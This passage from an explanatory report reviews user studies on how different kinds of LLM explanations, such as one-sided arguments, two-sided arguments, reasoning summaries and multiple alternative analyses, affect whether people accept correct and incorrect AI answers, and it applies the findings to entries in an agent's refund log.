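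Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each type of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
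| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

One-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, while arguments for and against helped them tell the two apart. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped in this way, but in their figures the summary also improved both rates, though by less. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

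People may also judge an explanation by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust mainly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning contained errors. Tidier displays don't necessarily help. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of diagrams of a model's reasoning, some participants said the organised layout made them more confident, but they were no more accurate than with the raw text. With the raw text, 17 of 18 answers were correct, so there was little room for improvement. Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar with their redesigned display for a web agent.

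Showing alternatives can also reduce misplaced trust. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with some statistical training estimated a relationship in a dataset, looked at what they believed were AI-generated analyses, and then estimated it again. Each person did this once with a single analysis and once with three or nine. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). People moved 0.28 less when they saw several analyses, but they found the task more demanding. Going from three analyses to nine helped further, but by a smaller amount.

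The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the single analysis always had the highest or lowest result of the nine. But people seem to need help thinking of alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific change to the analysis.

Unlike the alternatives in our refund log, each of these was an analysis that someone had run, with its own code and result, so a reader could see what would have followed from a different choice. The entry "Store credit, 0.6" contains no such information. A more useful entry would include the best argument for store credit, what happened when a developer reran the agent with that option in a test copy of the shop, and whether anyone had tested the effect of the $100 limit.
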